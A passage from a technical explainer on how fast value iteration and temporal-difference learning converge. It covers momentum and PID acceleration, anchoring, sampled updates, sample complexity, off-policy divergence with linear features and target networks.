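Choosing α as well as β improves the rate further. *A First-Order Approach To Accelerated Value Iteration* (Goyal and Grand-Clément, 2019) proves a rate of (1 − √κ)/(1 + √κ) for reversible chains, where κ = (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). At γ = 0.99 this is 0.868, with α ≈ 1.75 and β ≈ 0.75. In a reversible chain, the agent moves from any state s to any state s' as often as from s' to s in the long run, and the eigenvalues are all real, as Grand-Clément notes. The two-state example and the random walk on a ring are both reversible.

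Momentum can make the errors grow when the chain is not reversible, as when it circulates in one direction. Suppose four states form a cycle and the agent always moves to the next one. The transition matrix has eigenvalues 1, −1, i and −i. With γ = 0.99, α = 1 and β = 0.81, the eigenvalue i gives the root 0.61 + 1.46i, whose absolute value is about 1.58. An error of (1, 0, −1, 0) grows several-thousandfold within 20 updates, whereas ordinary value iteration would shrink it by 1% per update.

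The polynomial also shows that a little circulation is enough to make the method diverge. For α = 1, the method converges only if β + γλ lies inside an ellipse centred at zero, with semi-axes of 1 + β along the real axis and 1 − β along the imaginary axis. At β = 0.81 the ellipse is so thin that any eigenvalue with an imaginary part above about 0.19 makes the method diverge. The earlier three-state circle, where the agent moves clockwise with probability 0.9, has eigenvalues of −0.35 ± 0.78i. This chain mixes quickly, but momentum makes its errors grow by 38% per update.

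Akian and colleagues study a version based on Nesterov's accelerated gradient method. It moves the estimates further in the direction of the last change, then applies the Bellman update. For real, non-negative eigenvalues, the best setting guarantees a rate of 1 − √(1 − γ), which is again 0.9 at γ = 0.99. Because the Bellman update now also acts on the momentum, a mode with eigenvalue 0 still disappears in one update, and the difference in the two-state example shrinks by a factor of 0.753 per update.

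They also identify the exact region of complex eigenvalues compatible with this rate. The four-state cycle has eigenvalues far outside this region, and its estimates diverge even faster than under the heavy-ball method. Averaging each Bellman update with the old estimates, with a weight of about 2/3 on the update, enlarges the region. For γ = 0.99, the method then converges at a rate of at most 0.918 if every eigenvalue of P is real or has an absolute value up to 1/2. No other averaging weight allows a larger disc of complex eigenvalues.

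Combining more than two past estimates can speed up convergence further. With d estimates, Akian and colleagues obtain a rate of 1 − (1 − γ)^(1/d), which is 0.68 for γ = 0.99 and d = 4, but the conditions on the eigenvalues become stricter as d grows.

### Feedback control

PID value iteration, which Amir-massoud Farahmand and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh introduced in 2021, extends momentum with an idea from control engineering. A PID controller, such as one that holds an oven at a set temperature, reacts to the current error (the proportional term), to an accumulation of past errors (integral) and to the rate of change (derivative). Here the error signal is δₖ = T(Vₖ) − Vₖ, which the algorithm can observe. As Bedaywi, Rakhsha and Farahmand (2024), in *PID Accelerated Temporal Difference Algorithms*, describe it, the update is

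Vₖ₊₁ = Vₖ + κₚδₖ + κᵢmₖ₊₁ + κ_d(Vₖ − Vₖ₋₁),

where mₖ₊₁ = bmₖ + aδₖ is a running total of past signals that gradually forgets old ones. Without the integral term, this is the heavy-ball method with α = κₚ and β = κ_d.

For each eigenvalue of P, the algorithm tracks three numbers: the current error, the previous error and the running total. A 3 × 3 matrix updates them. For a fixed policy, the method converges if all the eigenvalues of these matrices are below 1 in absolute value, which holds for some gains κ but not others. Since the best gains depend on the problem, the algorithm can adjust them as it runs, by gradient descent on the squared length of the next error signal relative to the last one.

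Bedaywi and colleagues also prove that a version that learns from samples with shrinking step sizes converges under the weaker condition that every eigenvalue has a real part below 1. The heavy-ball setting that diverges on the four-state cycle meets this condition, because its largest root has a real part of 0.61.

### Momentum when the policy can change

These eigenvalue results for momentum and feedback control assume a fixed policy. When the policy must also be chosen, Akian and colleagues run policy iteration and accelerate the evaluation of each policy separately. They consider it inherently difficult to prove convergence when momentum is applied directly to the optimality update, because even for a single policy, convergence depends on fine details of the spectrum. In 2024, Bedaywi and colleagues left the theory of this case to future work.

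*Spectral Analysis of Heavy-Ball Q-Value Iteration* (Lee, 2026) gives a partial answer. All policies share the all-ones mode, so the polynomial with λ = 1 applies to it even while the policy is changing. For α ≤ 1, momentum speeds up this mode exactly when 0 < β < (1 − α(1 − γ))². If the error with its common level removed already has a smaller joint spectral radius than the full error, any sufficiently small β improves the overall worst-case rate. The theorem gives no bound on how small β must be, and its condition fails in many ordinary problems, such as the maze where the agent may stand still.

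Lee tested the method on a problem with two states and two actions at γ = 0.95. With α = 1 and β = 0.6, the largest error after 120 updates was 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, compared with 0.028 for ordinary value iteration. The all-ones mode explains both numbers. Its rate is 0.95 under ordinary value iteration, while the polynomial for Lee's method has roots of 0.8 and 0.75. Recentring would have done much better here, because the optimal policy has a second eigenvalue of only 0.18, so each update would multiply the error by about 0.18 in the long run.

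In a second test, a simulated taxi had to pick up and deliver a passenger in a problem with 500 states, with γ = 0.99 and α = 0.5. After 100 updates the largest error was 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ without momentum and 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with β = 0.15. The all-ones mode cannot explain this improvement, because an error in that mode would have shrunk by only about 40% in 100 ordinary updates. In the standard version of this problem, the taxi's moves are deterministic and delivery ends the episode, much as in the corridor, where every eigenvalue of P is 0. For λ = 0 the polynomial predicts that momentum reduces the factor multiplying the error at each update from 0.5 to 0.39. However, full updates with α = 1 and no momentum should give exact values after a few dozen updates at most, so much of the apparent benefit comes from the slow baseline.

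*Heavy-Ball Q-Learning with Residual Weighting Correction* (Lee, 2026) considers updates that change some state-action pairs more than others, as happens when an agent visits some pairs more often. The all-ones vector is then usually no longer an eigenvector. Lee adds a correction that restores it as an eigenvector and proves that momentum can speed up this mode, but does not prove a speed-up in the other directions.

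### Anchoring

Anchoring, which the previous section mentioned for average reward, pulls every new estimate back towards the starting estimate V₀. Lee and Ryu, in *Accelerating Value Iteration with Anchoring*, use the update

Vₖ = bₖV₀ + (1 − bₖ)T(Vₖ₋₁), where bₖ = 1/(1 + γ⁻² + … + γ⁻²ᵏ).

The pull toward the starting point weakens as k grows, and it can help even when that point is a bad one. For example, for a fixed policy at γ = 1, if a solution exists, bₖ = 1/(k + 1) and k updates multiply the initial error along each mode by the average of 1, λ, λ², …, λᵏ. If λ = −1, these terms alternate in sign and nearly cancel, whereas the error in ordinary value iteration would keep flipping sign without shrinking.

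The benefit is in the Bellman error, the largest entry of T(V) − V in absolute value, which measures how far the estimates are from satisfying the Bellman equation. In the same setting, each mode of T(Vₖ) − Vₖ is (λᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1) times its initial error, so its magnitude is at most 2/(k + 1) times that of the initial error. Lee and Ryu prove nearly the same bound for γ close to 1, and their proof extends to the optimality update. At γ = 0.999, the Bellman error for a fixed policy after 99 updates is at most 0.021 times the initial distance from the true values, compared with at most 1.81 times for ordinary value iteration. Ordinary value iteration reaches its bound on periodic chains.

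However, anchoring does not bring the estimates closer to the true values. Lee and Ryu's bound on the distance to the true values is worse than the ordinary one by a constant factor. For the all-ones mode, the anchored error is γᵏ(1 + γ)/(1 + γᵏ⁺¹) times the initial error, which approaches twice the ordinary error when γ is close to 1 and k is large. The Bellman error can still be small because the first stopping rule multiplies it by 1/(1 − γ) to bound the distance.

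For the Bellman error, anchoring is close to the best that methods of this type can achieve. Lee and Ryu consider all methods that form each new estimate by adding to V₀ some combination of the changes T(V) − V seen so far. For any k, there is a problem with k + 2 states for which all such methods have a Bellman error after k updates of at least

γᵏ/(1 + γ + … + γᵏ)

times the initial distance. The problem is essentially a corridor, and at γ = 1 the limit is 1/(k + 1), as in their bound for average reward. When the first update raises every estimate or lowers every estimate, the guarantee for anchoring is within a factor of 4 of this limit for a fixed policy, and at γ = 1 the two can match exactly. The limit covers ordinary value iteration and both kinds of momentum. It does not cover recentring or deflation, which also add vectors that do not come from earlier updates.

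### Multi-step returns

A Bellman update looks one step ahead before it relies on the current estimates. If it looks n steps ahead, it multiplies each mode by (γλ)ⁿ. The method known as TD(λ) averages over all n, giving the n-step version a weight of (1 − τ)τⁿ⁻¹, where the trace parameter τ is between 0 and 1. Summing the geometric series gives a factor of

γλ(1 − τ)/(1 − γλτ).

At τ = 0 this is the ordinary factor γλ, and it tends to 0 as τ approaches 1, because the update then relies only on rewards. With γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.9, the all-ones mode is multiplied by 0.099/0.109 ≈ 0.908 at each update.

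Multi-step returns speed up every mode with a non-zero eigenvalue, real or complex. They multiply the one-step factor γλ by (1 − τ)/(1 − γλτ), whose denominator is larger than its numerator in absolute value because |γλ| is below 1. The next table gives the long-run factor per update at γ = 0.99.

| Method | Common level (λ = 1) | Difference in the two-state example (λ = 0.7) | Four-state cycle (λ = i) |
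|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary update | 0.99 | 0.693 | 0.99 |
| Recentring | removed | 0.693 | 0.99 |
| Heavy ball, α = 1, β = 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.58 |
| Nesterov's version | 0.9 | 0.753 | 1.93 |
| Multi-step returns, τ = 0.9 | 0.908 | 0.184 | 0.074 |

But a multi-step update does more work than the others. To compute one exactly, we have to solve

(I − γτP)V_new = r + γ(1 − τ)PV,

which is another splitting of the original equation. Solving it by iteration is like evaluating the policy with a discount factor of γτ = 0.891, and 100-fold accuracy takes 40 ordinary updates. At a rate of 0.908, the estimates need 48 multi-step updates for a 100-fold reduction, or about 1,900 ordinary updates in total, compared with 459 for plain value iteration. For a planner who knows P, multi-step returns therefore save nothing in this case. An agent that learns from experience doesn't have to solve the equation,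 because the rewards it collects along the way supply the sum, although longer returns are usually noisier.

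## What changes when updates are learned from samples?

An agent that doesn't know the transition matrix P sees only one next state at a time, so it cannot average over the possible ones. TD learning uses the observed state in place of that average and changes its estimate by a small step each time, so that random errors largely cancel over many updates. On average, the error still follows a linear rule, but small steps change which modes are slow, and noise often affects learning time more than the modes do.

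### The average update

Suppose that each state has its own entry in a table. (The next section lets states share parameters.) After moving from s to s' and collecting a reward r, the agent changes one entry:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s') − V(s)].

The bracket is the TD error, and α is the step size. To begin with, let a simulator supply one transition from every state, so that all the entries change together. The sampled values of V(s') average to PV. If w is the difference between the sampled and the average update, the error follows

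e ← [I − α(I − γP)]e + αw.

The noise w has mean zero whatever the current estimates are, so the expected error obeys the same rule without the noise. The eigenvectors of P are still eigenvectors of the new matrix, and one update multiplies the mode with eigenvalue λ by

1 − α(1 − γλ).

In the two-state example, with γ = 0.9 and eigenvalues 1 and 0.7, each update with a step size of 0.1 multiplies the error in the common level by 0.99 and the error in the difference between the states by 0.963. Reducing these errors 100-fold takes 459 and 123 updates, respectively, compared with 44 and 10 full Bellman updates.

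### Unequal visits

Without a simulator, the agent updates only the state it is in. Lee and Kim (2022), in *Finite-Time Accuracy of Temporal-Difference Learning Under Schur-Stable Recursions*, model this by drawing each state s independently with probability d(s), its long-run visit frequency. If D is the matrix with these frequencies on its diagonal, the error follows

e ← [I − αD(I − γP)]e + αw.

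In the two-state example, the frequencies are 2/3 and 1/3. The slowest mode changes from equal values in both states to roughly (1, 1.32), because state 2 receives half as many updates and lags behind. This mode shrinks by a factor of 0.9952 per single-state update, so a 100-fold reduction takes 963 updates. With the simulator, the same reduction takes 918 transitions, two for each of the 459 updates.

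Lee and Kim prove convergence with an averaging argument like the one for the full update. For α below 1, every entry of the new matrix is non-negative, and row s sums to 1 − αd(s)(1 − γ). Each update therefore multiplies the largest expected error by at most 1 − αd_min(1 − γ), where d_min is the lowest visit frequency. The visit frequencies must be positive but need not come from the policy under evaluation, so off-policy learning with a table also converges, provided that the agent reweights its samples so that the targets are right on average.

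### Small steps change the order of the modes

Let the step size shrink while the number of updates grows, so that t = αk stays fixed after k updates. With equal visits, the factor 1 − α(1 − γλ), raised to the power t/α, tends to

exp(−t(1 − γλ)).

The error then follows a smooth flow, and the size of each mode decays at rate 1 − γ Re(λ). The slowest mode under small steps is therefore the one whose λ has the largest real part, rather than the largest absolute value as with full updates. The next table compares the two at γ = 0.9, with factors given as absolute values.

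| λ | Where it occurs | Full update: factor | Updates for 100-fold | α = 0.1: factor | Updates for 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common level | 0.9 | 44 | 0.99 | 459 |
| 0.7 | Two-state example | 0.63 | 10 | 0.963 | 123 |
| 0 | One-step mixing | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 44 |
| i | Four-state cycle | 0.9 | 44 | 0.904 | 46 |
| −1 | Two states that always swap | 0.9 | 44 | 0.81 | 22 |

Full updates flip the sign of the mode with λ = −1 each time. A small step never overshoots, and each state's estimate moves the other's in the right direction, so this mode becomes the fastest to converge.

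The same reasoning explains why Bedaywi and colleagues needed only eigenvalues with real parts below 1 for their sampled algorithm. A partial step of size α turns an eigenvalue z of the full update into 1 − α(1 − z). If the real part of z is below 1, this new eigenvalue lies inside the unit circle for small enough α. The heavy-ball setting that diverged on the four-state cycle is stable on average when α is below about 0.34.

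Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, use the flow to study the path that the estimates take. The faster modes fade first, so the error comes to point along the all-ones vector. Even if all rewards are zero, the estimates on their way to zero reflect the transitions. When several estimates learn in parallel from different starting points, their errors together come to span the slowest modes. Lyle and Rowland pick out these modes by the absolute value of λ, which is the order for full updates and not for the flow. If the eigenvalues are 1, −0.8 and 0.5, the two slowest modes under the flow are those of 1 and 0.5. (In a later section, neural-network experiments put the flow to use.)

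Monte Carlo learning waits for the whole discounted sum of rewards, called the return, and moves V(s) towards it without bootstrapping. The return's average is the true value, so the average update is e ← (1 − α)e, and every mode decays as exp(−t). Lyle and Rowland point out that the estimates therefore move to the true values in a straight line and gain no information about the transitions on the way.

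Monte Carlo learning needs fewer updates than TD learning for modes with a positive real part. In the two-state example with α = 0.1, reducing the error 100-fold takes 44 updates for both modes. But each return has to run for about 44 steps before the remaining rewards count for less than 1%, so Monte Carlo learning uses about 1,900 transitions per state, compared with 459 for TD learning.

### The noise floor

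With a constant step size, new noise keeps arriving and the estimates never settle. For a real eigenvalue and a small step size, the variance of a mode levels off at about

α × (noise variance) / (2(1 − γλ)).

Slow modes have a higher floor for the same noise because noise takes longer to decay in them. In the two-state example with the simulator and α = 0.1, the standard deviation of the fluctuations settles at 0.42 for the common level and 0.46 for the difference between the states. Cutting α to 0.01 lowers these to 0.13 and 0.14, but reducing the initial error in the common level 100-fold then takes 4,603 updates.

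The floor also changes the comparison with Monte Carlo learning. Once the TD estimates are roughly right, the TD target for state 1 has a variance of about 0.53, while the return, which is the Monte Carlo target, has a variance of 3.2. Yet at α = 0.1 the estimate for state 1 fluctuates slightly more under TD learning (about 0.45) than under Monte Carlo learning (about 0.41), because TD learning's slow modes accumulate more of the noise.

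Lee and Kim's bound on the final error scales correctly with α but is very loose. For n states, its constant part is 6n√α / (√d_min (1 − γ)^1.5), which equals 208 in the two-state example at α = 0.1. The true floor for single-state updates is about 0.7, and every estimate in this problem stays between −10 and 10. *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (Bhandari, Russo and Singal, 2018) derives an earlier bound by treating TD learning much like stochastic gradient descent, which follows noisy slopes of a loss function. As Lee and Kim restate it for a table, that bound has the same power of 1 − γ but requires α to be at most d_min(1 − γ)/8, or 0.004 here, while Lee and Kim's allows any α below 1.

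### Decreasing steps and averaging

Decreasing step sizes remove the floor. The usual conditions require the steps to have an infinite sum, so that learning does not stall, and their squares to have a finite sum, so that the effect of the noise vanishes. These conditions guarantee convergence but provide little information about its speed. With α = 1/k at the kth update, the common level shrinks only as k^−(1−γ). At γ = 0.9, a 100-fold reduction would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ updates.

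Rescaling the steps to 1/(1 + (1 − γ)k) solves this. Successive factors for the common level then cancel, and their product after k updates is exactly 1/(1 + (1 − γ)k), so the same reduction takes 990 updates. *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2021) lists earlier guarantees that show the same contrast. A 2003 guarantee for steps of 1/k contains a factor of 2^(1/(1−γ)), which is about 10³⁰ at γ = 0.99, while the guarantees for rescaled steps grow only as a power of the effective horizon.

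Another solution is to keep the steps fairly large and report the average of all the estimates so far, a method that Boris Polyak and David Ruppert devised independently. Khamaru, Pananjady and colleagues (2020), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning Optimal?*, prove that for steps of k^−ω, with ω between 1/2 and 1, the averaged error after N updates is eventually close to a Gaussian with covariance

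(1/N)(I − γP)⁻¹ S (I − γP)⁻ᵀ,

where S is the covariance of one sampled target at the true values and the last factor is the transpose of the inverse. No method can do better in the long run. In the two-state example with N = 10,000, this gives standard deviations of 0.058 for the common level and 0.033 for the difference.

However, this long-run behavior can take many samples to appear. Khamaru and colleagues simulated averaged TD learning 1,000 times at each of several discount factors, with sample sizes of 8/(1 − γ)² and 8/(1 − γ)³. With constant, polynomial and rescaled step sizes, the error grew faster with the horizon than their lower bound did. They proved that a modified algorithm comes within logarithmic factors of the bound at realistic sample sizes. The algorithm periodically estimates one update accurately from a large batch, and between batches it uses samples to estimate only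 the small changes from that update.

### How many samples are needed?

Eigenvalues enter the covariance formula through (I − γP)⁻¹, which multiplies the noise in each mode by 1/(1 − γλ). But the formula also contains S, which depends on how much the values of the possible next states differ, and therefore on the rewards. Khamaru and colleagues built a family of two-state problems that isolates this effect. In state 1, the agent receives a reward of 1 and moves to state 2 with probability about (1 − γ)/3. Once in state 2, it stays there and receives a reward of 1 − (1 − γ)^ζ at each step. Changing ζ leaves P and its eigenvalues unchanged, but the smallest achievable error scales as (1 − γ)^−(1.5−ζ). At γ = 0.99, raising ζ from 0.5 to 1.5 reduces this error 100-fold, so reaching the same accuracy takes 1/10,000 as many samples.

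The hardest case in the family is ζ = 0, where state 2 gives no reward. At γ = 0.99, the value of state 1 is 75. Near the true values, a sampled target for state 1 is usually 0.25 too high and occasionally 74 too low, with a standard deviation of 4.3. Solving the Bellman equation multiplies the resulting error by 75. Estimating the value with a standard error of 1 therefore takes about 104,000 samples, compared with 91 at γ = 0.9. Making the horizon ten times as long requires over a thousand times as many samples, but planning with a known P requires only about ten times as many updates. The number of samples grows roughly as the cube of 1/(1 − γ), with one power coming from the variance of the noise and two from squaring the amplification.

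Li and colleagues prove that this is also how TD learning behaves in the worst case. With the simulator, it brings every state's value within ε ≤ 1 of the truth using on the order of

n / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples in total, apart from logarithmic factors. This matches a lower bound for all algorithms, without any averaging. The result does not contradict Khamaru and colleagues, who compare TD learning with the best achievable error on each particular problem and not just on the hardest one.

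Q-learning is TD learning for action values, with the highest estimate at the next state as part of the target. Li and colleagues show that with m ≥ 2 actions per state it needs on the order of

nm / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

samples, and that on one problem with four states the fourth power is unavoidable. Other algorithms need only the third. The extra power comes from overestimation. If two actions are equally good, the higher of their two noisy estimates is too high on average, and bootstrapping feeds this bias back into later targets.

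A rough calculation gives both powers of 1/(1 − γ). In the worst case, the noise in a target has variance of order 1/(1 − γ). Under TD learning with a constant step size α, the slow mode fluctuates by about √α/(1 − γ), so an accuracy of ε requires α to be of order ε²(1 − γ)². In Q-learning, the estimates of two equally good actions differ by about √(α/(1 − γ)), and feedback multiplies the resulting bias by up to 1/(1 − γ), so α must be of order ε²(1 − γ)³. In either case, the initial error takes about 1/(α(1 − γ)) updates to decay, so the number of updates grows as the third power of 1/(1 − γ) for TD learning and the fourth for Q-learning.

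Li and colleagues also cover Q-learning from a single trajectory, where successive states are correlated. If μ_min is the long-run frequency of the rarest state-action pair, the number of steps is of order

1/(μ_min(1 − γ)⁴ε²) + (mixing time)/(μ_min(1 − γ)).

Slow mixing adds a delay that barely depends on the desired accuracy.

### Subtracting a baseline

As γ approaches 1, the eigenvalue of I − γP for the all-ones mode approaches zero, which slows this mode's convergence and amplifies its noise. Relative TD learning applies recentring to sampled updates. It subtracts c times a weighted average of the current estimates from every TD error, where c > 0 and the weights are fixed and sum to 1. If all states receive equal updates, the factor for the all-ones mode becomes 1 − α(1 − γ + c), and the other factors stay the same. In the two-state example, with α = 0.1 and c = 1, this lowers the mode's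 factor per update from 0.99 to 0.89.

The baseline also changes what the estimates converge to. If we weight the states by their long-run frequencies, the limit in the two-state example is (1.507, −1.196) instead of (7.568, 4.865). The difference between the two values is still 2.703, and ranking actions requires only this difference. An agent that also needs the common level can recover it by multiplying the average estimate by 11, but this multiplies the noise by 11 too, so the baseline doesn't make the common level easier to estimate.

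*Stability and Sensitivity Analysis of Relative Temporal-Difference Learning* (Sakha, Kamalapurkar and Meyn, 2026) extends earlier theory for tables to states that share features. If the weights are the long-run visit frequencies, the average update is stable for every c ≥ 0, and the long-run variance and bias stay bounded as γ approaches 1. The bias is an average error proportional to the step size. The main theorem does not cover tables, because it excludes features that can represent a constant value. With shared features, the baseline can also change more than the common level.

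A baseline can itself cause instability. Differential TD learning, a method for average reward (γ = 1), subtracts an estimate of the average reward from each reward. Each time V changes, the method changes this estimate by η times as much, where η > 0 is a parameter. The estimate therefore tracks η times the sum of all the value estimates and acts as a baseline. If each state's step size depends on how often the agent has visited that state, the matrix I − γP becomes I − P + ηJ, where J is the all-ones matrix, and the average update is stable for every η. Most practitioners instead use one step-size schedule for all states, which puts D in front of the matrix.

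*On the Divergence of Differential Temporal Difference Learning without Local Clocks* (Antrobius and Zhang, 2026) shows that this can destroy stability. In its 25-state example, the policy being evaluated usually keeps the agent in one normal state. The agent occasionally enters one of 23 failure states and returns through a recovery state. The data come from another policy, which visits the normal state about 96% of the time. The small-step flow is stable only if η is below 1/550 or above 3/550, so raising η can first destroy stability and then restore it. Discounted TD learning with a table avoids this problem because its averaging argument holds for any positive visit frequencies. In differential TD, the baseline puts negative entries in the update matrix, so that argument no longer applies.

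The instability is weak. At η = 1/275 and a step size of 0.1, the unstable mode would take about 128,000 updates to grow by a factor of e. Antrobius and Zhang still saw growing oscillations in all ten runs they report at this η with a shared, slowly decreasing step size. They proved that the flow is unstable, but it is still unknown whether the sampled algorithm diverges with probability 1.

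## What happens when states share parameters?

Many problems have far too many states for a table with one entry per state, so methods usually compute all the estimates from a smaller set of shared parameters. An update for one state then changes other states' estimates too, which can make the error grow without limit, even when γ is below 1 and there is no noise.

### The average update with features

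Linear function approximation describes each state s by a list of numbers φ(s), called its features, and estimates the state's value as a weighted sum of those features. If Φ is the matrix whose rows are these lists and w is the vector of weights, the estimates are V = Φw. A table is the special case Φ = I.

After moving from s to s' and collecting a reward r, TD learning makes the change

w ← w + α[r + γφ(s')ᵀw − φ(s)ᵀw]φ(s).

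The bracket is the TD error, as before. The factor φ(s) gives most of the correction to the parameters that matter most for V(s). Let d(s) be the share of updates that state s receives, and let D be the diagonal matrix of these shares. The average update is then

w ← w + αΦᵀD(r + γPΦw − Φw).

If w* is a parameter vector that this update leaves unchanged, the error w − w* follows

w − w* ← [I + αΦᵀD(γP − I)Φ](w − w*).

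As with a table, this rule approximates a continuous flow when the steps are small. The error decays if every eigenvalue of ΦᵀD(γP − I)Φ has a negative real part. If any eigenvalue has a positive real part, some errors grow at every step size. *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Greenwald and Parr, 2025) shows that the step sizes for which the rule converges form an interval starting at 0. When no eigenvalue is zero, the upper end of that interval is the smallest value of 2|Re(ν)|/|ν|² over the eigenvalues ν of this matrix.

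When a table stores a separate value for each state, the eigenvalues always have negative real parts, because each update averages the errors with non-negative weights that sum to less than 1. When states share parameters through features, some of these weights can become negative or too large, so γ < 1 no longer guarantees negative real parts.

### Why learning from the policy's own data converges

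Suppose that the agent follows the policy it is evaluating, so that d is the stationary distribution and dP = d. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that TD learning with linear features then converges with probability 1 for suitably decreasing step sizes. Their proof uses a norm that weights each state by how often the agent visits it:

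‖x‖_D² = Σ d(s)x(s)².

P cannot expand this norm. Each entry of Px is an average of the entries of x, and the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. Therefore

‖Px‖_D² ≤ Σₛ d(s) Σₛ' P(s, s')x(s')² = Σₛ' d(s')x(s')² = ‖x‖_D².

The first equality uses dP = d. If u is any non-zero parameter error and x = Φu is the resulting error in the values, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives xᵀDPx ≤ ‖x‖_D‖Px‖_D ≤ ‖x‖_D², and so

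uᵀΦᵀD(γP − I)Φu = γxᵀDPx − ‖x‖_D² ≤ −(1 − γ)‖x‖_D².

If the features are linearly independent, x is non-zero and the right-hand side is negative. Every eigenvalue of the matrix then has a negative real part, so the average update converges for small α. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy remarked that one can simply eliminate redundant features. Wu and colleagues later presented convergence without linearly independent features as new.

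### How good is the limit?

The true values v usually do not have the form Φw. Let Π be the projection that replaces any vector with the closest vector of that form in the weighted norm. TD learning converges to the solution of

Φw* = Π(r + γPΦw*),

the projected Bellman equation. The best possible approximation is Πv, with an error of ε = ‖Πv − v‖_D, and TD learning generally does somewhat worse. The vector v − Πv is perpendicular, in the weighted sense, to every vector of the form Φw, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

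‖Φw* − v‖_D² = ε² + ‖Φw* − Πv‖_D² ≤ ε² + γ²‖Φw* − v‖_D².

The inequality holds because Φw* − Πv = γΠP(Φw* − v), and neither Π nor P expands the norm. Hence

‖Φw* − v‖_D ≤ ε/√(1 − γ²).

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's main theorem has the weaker factor 1/(1 − γ), and a footnote credits V. Papavassiliou with the improvement. At γ = 0.99, the weaker factor is 100 and the improved one is 7.1.

In the two-state example, suppose that a single parameter w gives state 1 the value w and state 2 the value 2w. This feature is a poor choice because state 1 has the higher true value. At γ = 0.9 the true values are (7.568, 4.865), the best fit is (4.14, 8.29), and TD learning converges to (2.56, 5.13). The errors of the best fit and the TD solution in the weighted norm are 3.42 and 4.09. Their ratio is 1.19, below the bound of 2.29.

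Multi-step returns bring the limit closer to the best fit. At γ = 0.9, a trace parameter of τ = 0.9 lowers the sharper bound from 2.29 to 1.14, and τ = 1 lowers it to exactly 1.

The convergence proof also depends on linearity. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a chain with three states and no rewards in which a single parameter moves the estimates along a spiral. A Bellman update brings the estimates closer to their true value of zero but also rotates them, so the point on the spiral nearest to the result is further out than where they started. TD learning therefore diverges along the spiral, even though it learns from the policy's own data. They call the example "somewhat contrived" and leave open whether such divergence can happen with neural networks.

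### Two states and one parameter

Off-policy learning can diverge even with linear features. Suppose again that two states have the values w and 2w. State 1 always leads to state 2, there are no rewards, and the agent updates only state 1. The correct parameter is w = 0. The TD error is γ × 2w − w, so each update gives

w ← [1 + α(2γ − 1)]w.

The factor is greater than 1 for every γ above 1/2, whatever the step size. At γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1 it is 1.08, so w grows tenfold about every 30 updates. Raising the estimate for state 1 towards its target raises the target by 2γ times as much. Updating state 2 would correct this, but the agent never updates it.

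The original two-state chain can diverge too. With the same feature at γ = 0.99, the average update multiplies the error in w by

1 + α(0.089d(1) − 0.436d(2)).

The policy spends two thirds of its time in state 1, which makes this factor less than 1, but the error grows if state 1 receives more than about 83% of the updates.

In the shorter *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy report that no other sampling distribution is safe in general. For any distribution that differs from the stationary one, they can find a chain and a set of features for which TD learning diverges. (The discount factor may have to be close to 1.)

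Leemon Baird's 1995 counterexample shows that learning can diverge even with more parameters than states. It has seven states and eight parameters. Six of the states have values 2wᵢ + w₈, for i from 1 to 6, and the seventh has value w₇ + 2w₈. The policy being evaluated always moves to the seventh state, but the agent updates all seven states equally often. All rewards are zero, so w = 0 gives the exact values. Yet at γ = 0.99 the matrix ΦᵀD(γP − I)Φ has an eigenvalue of about 0.24, so with α = 0.01 the parameters eventually grow tenfold about every 960 expected updates, even though these have no sampling noise.

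### The deadly triad

Researchers call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning the deadly triad. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) notes that value estimates can easily diverge when an algorithm uses all three. Removing any one of them stops the divergence in the example with values w and 2w. To complete the chain, let state 2 lead back to itself, and take γ = 0.9.

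- Without bootstrapping, the target is the observed return, which is 0. An update at state 1 multiplies w by 1 − α.
- Without off-policy learning, the agent soon reaches state 2 and stays there, so nearly all the updates are at state 2. Each of them multiplies w by 1 − 0.4α.
- Without shared parameters, raising the estimate for state 1 leaves the estimate for state 2 unchanged. The target stays fixed and the estimate for state 1 settles.

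In general, learning without bootstrapping is stable because the matrix is −ΦᵀDΦ, whose eigenvalues are negative for any sampling distribution if the features are linearly independent. Tabular learning is stable by the averaging argument, as long as every state keeps receiving updates. On-policy learning is stable because Π and P are both non-expansive in the same norm.

Off-policy learning breaks this match because P can expand the norm weighted by D when d is not stationary, although the projection still cannot. For instance, if all the weight is on state 1, P turns the values (w, 2w) into (2w, 2w) and doubles their norm. Baird's chain is a small version of the earlier hub example, in which the first update also increased the Euclidean norm of the error.

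*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that deep Q-networks have all three elements. They estimate action values with a neural network, bootstrap from the network's own estimates, and learn about the greedy policy while sometimes acting at random. They have still been very successful in practice, and one common explanation is that they use target networks.

### One equation and three methods

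A target network supplies the learning targets from an older copy of the parameters. The learner holds this copy fixed for m updates, then replaces it with the current parameters. With m = 1 this is ordinary TD learning. If the learner instead fits the parameters completely to each set of fixed targets, the method is fitted Q-iteration. (The name refers to action values, but the algebra is the same for state values.)

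Wu and colleagues show that all three methods solve the same linear equations. Let C = ΦᵀDΦ, A = ΦᵀD(I − γP)Φ and b = ΦᵀDr. The projected Bellman equation becomes

Aw = b,

and each method repeats the update

w ← w + M(b − Aw)

with its own choice of matrix M, which numerical analysts call a preconditioner. The error is multiplied by I − MA each time. Changing M changes the speed and stability of the iteration but not the solution. It amounts to splitting A into two parts and solving for one of them while using old values in the other, as deflation did with the original Bellman equation.

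Assume that the features are linearly independent and that A is invertible, and write F = γC⁻¹ΦᵀDPΦ.

| Method | Preconditioner M | Matrix multiplying the error | Converges when |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD learning | αI | I − αA | All eigenvalues of A have positive real parts and α is small enough |
| Fitted Q-iteration | C⁻¹ | F | The spectral radius of F is below 1 |
| Target fixed for m updates | [I − (I − αC)ᵐ]C⁻¹ | F + (I − αC)ᵐ(I − F) | The spectral radius of this matrix is below 1 |

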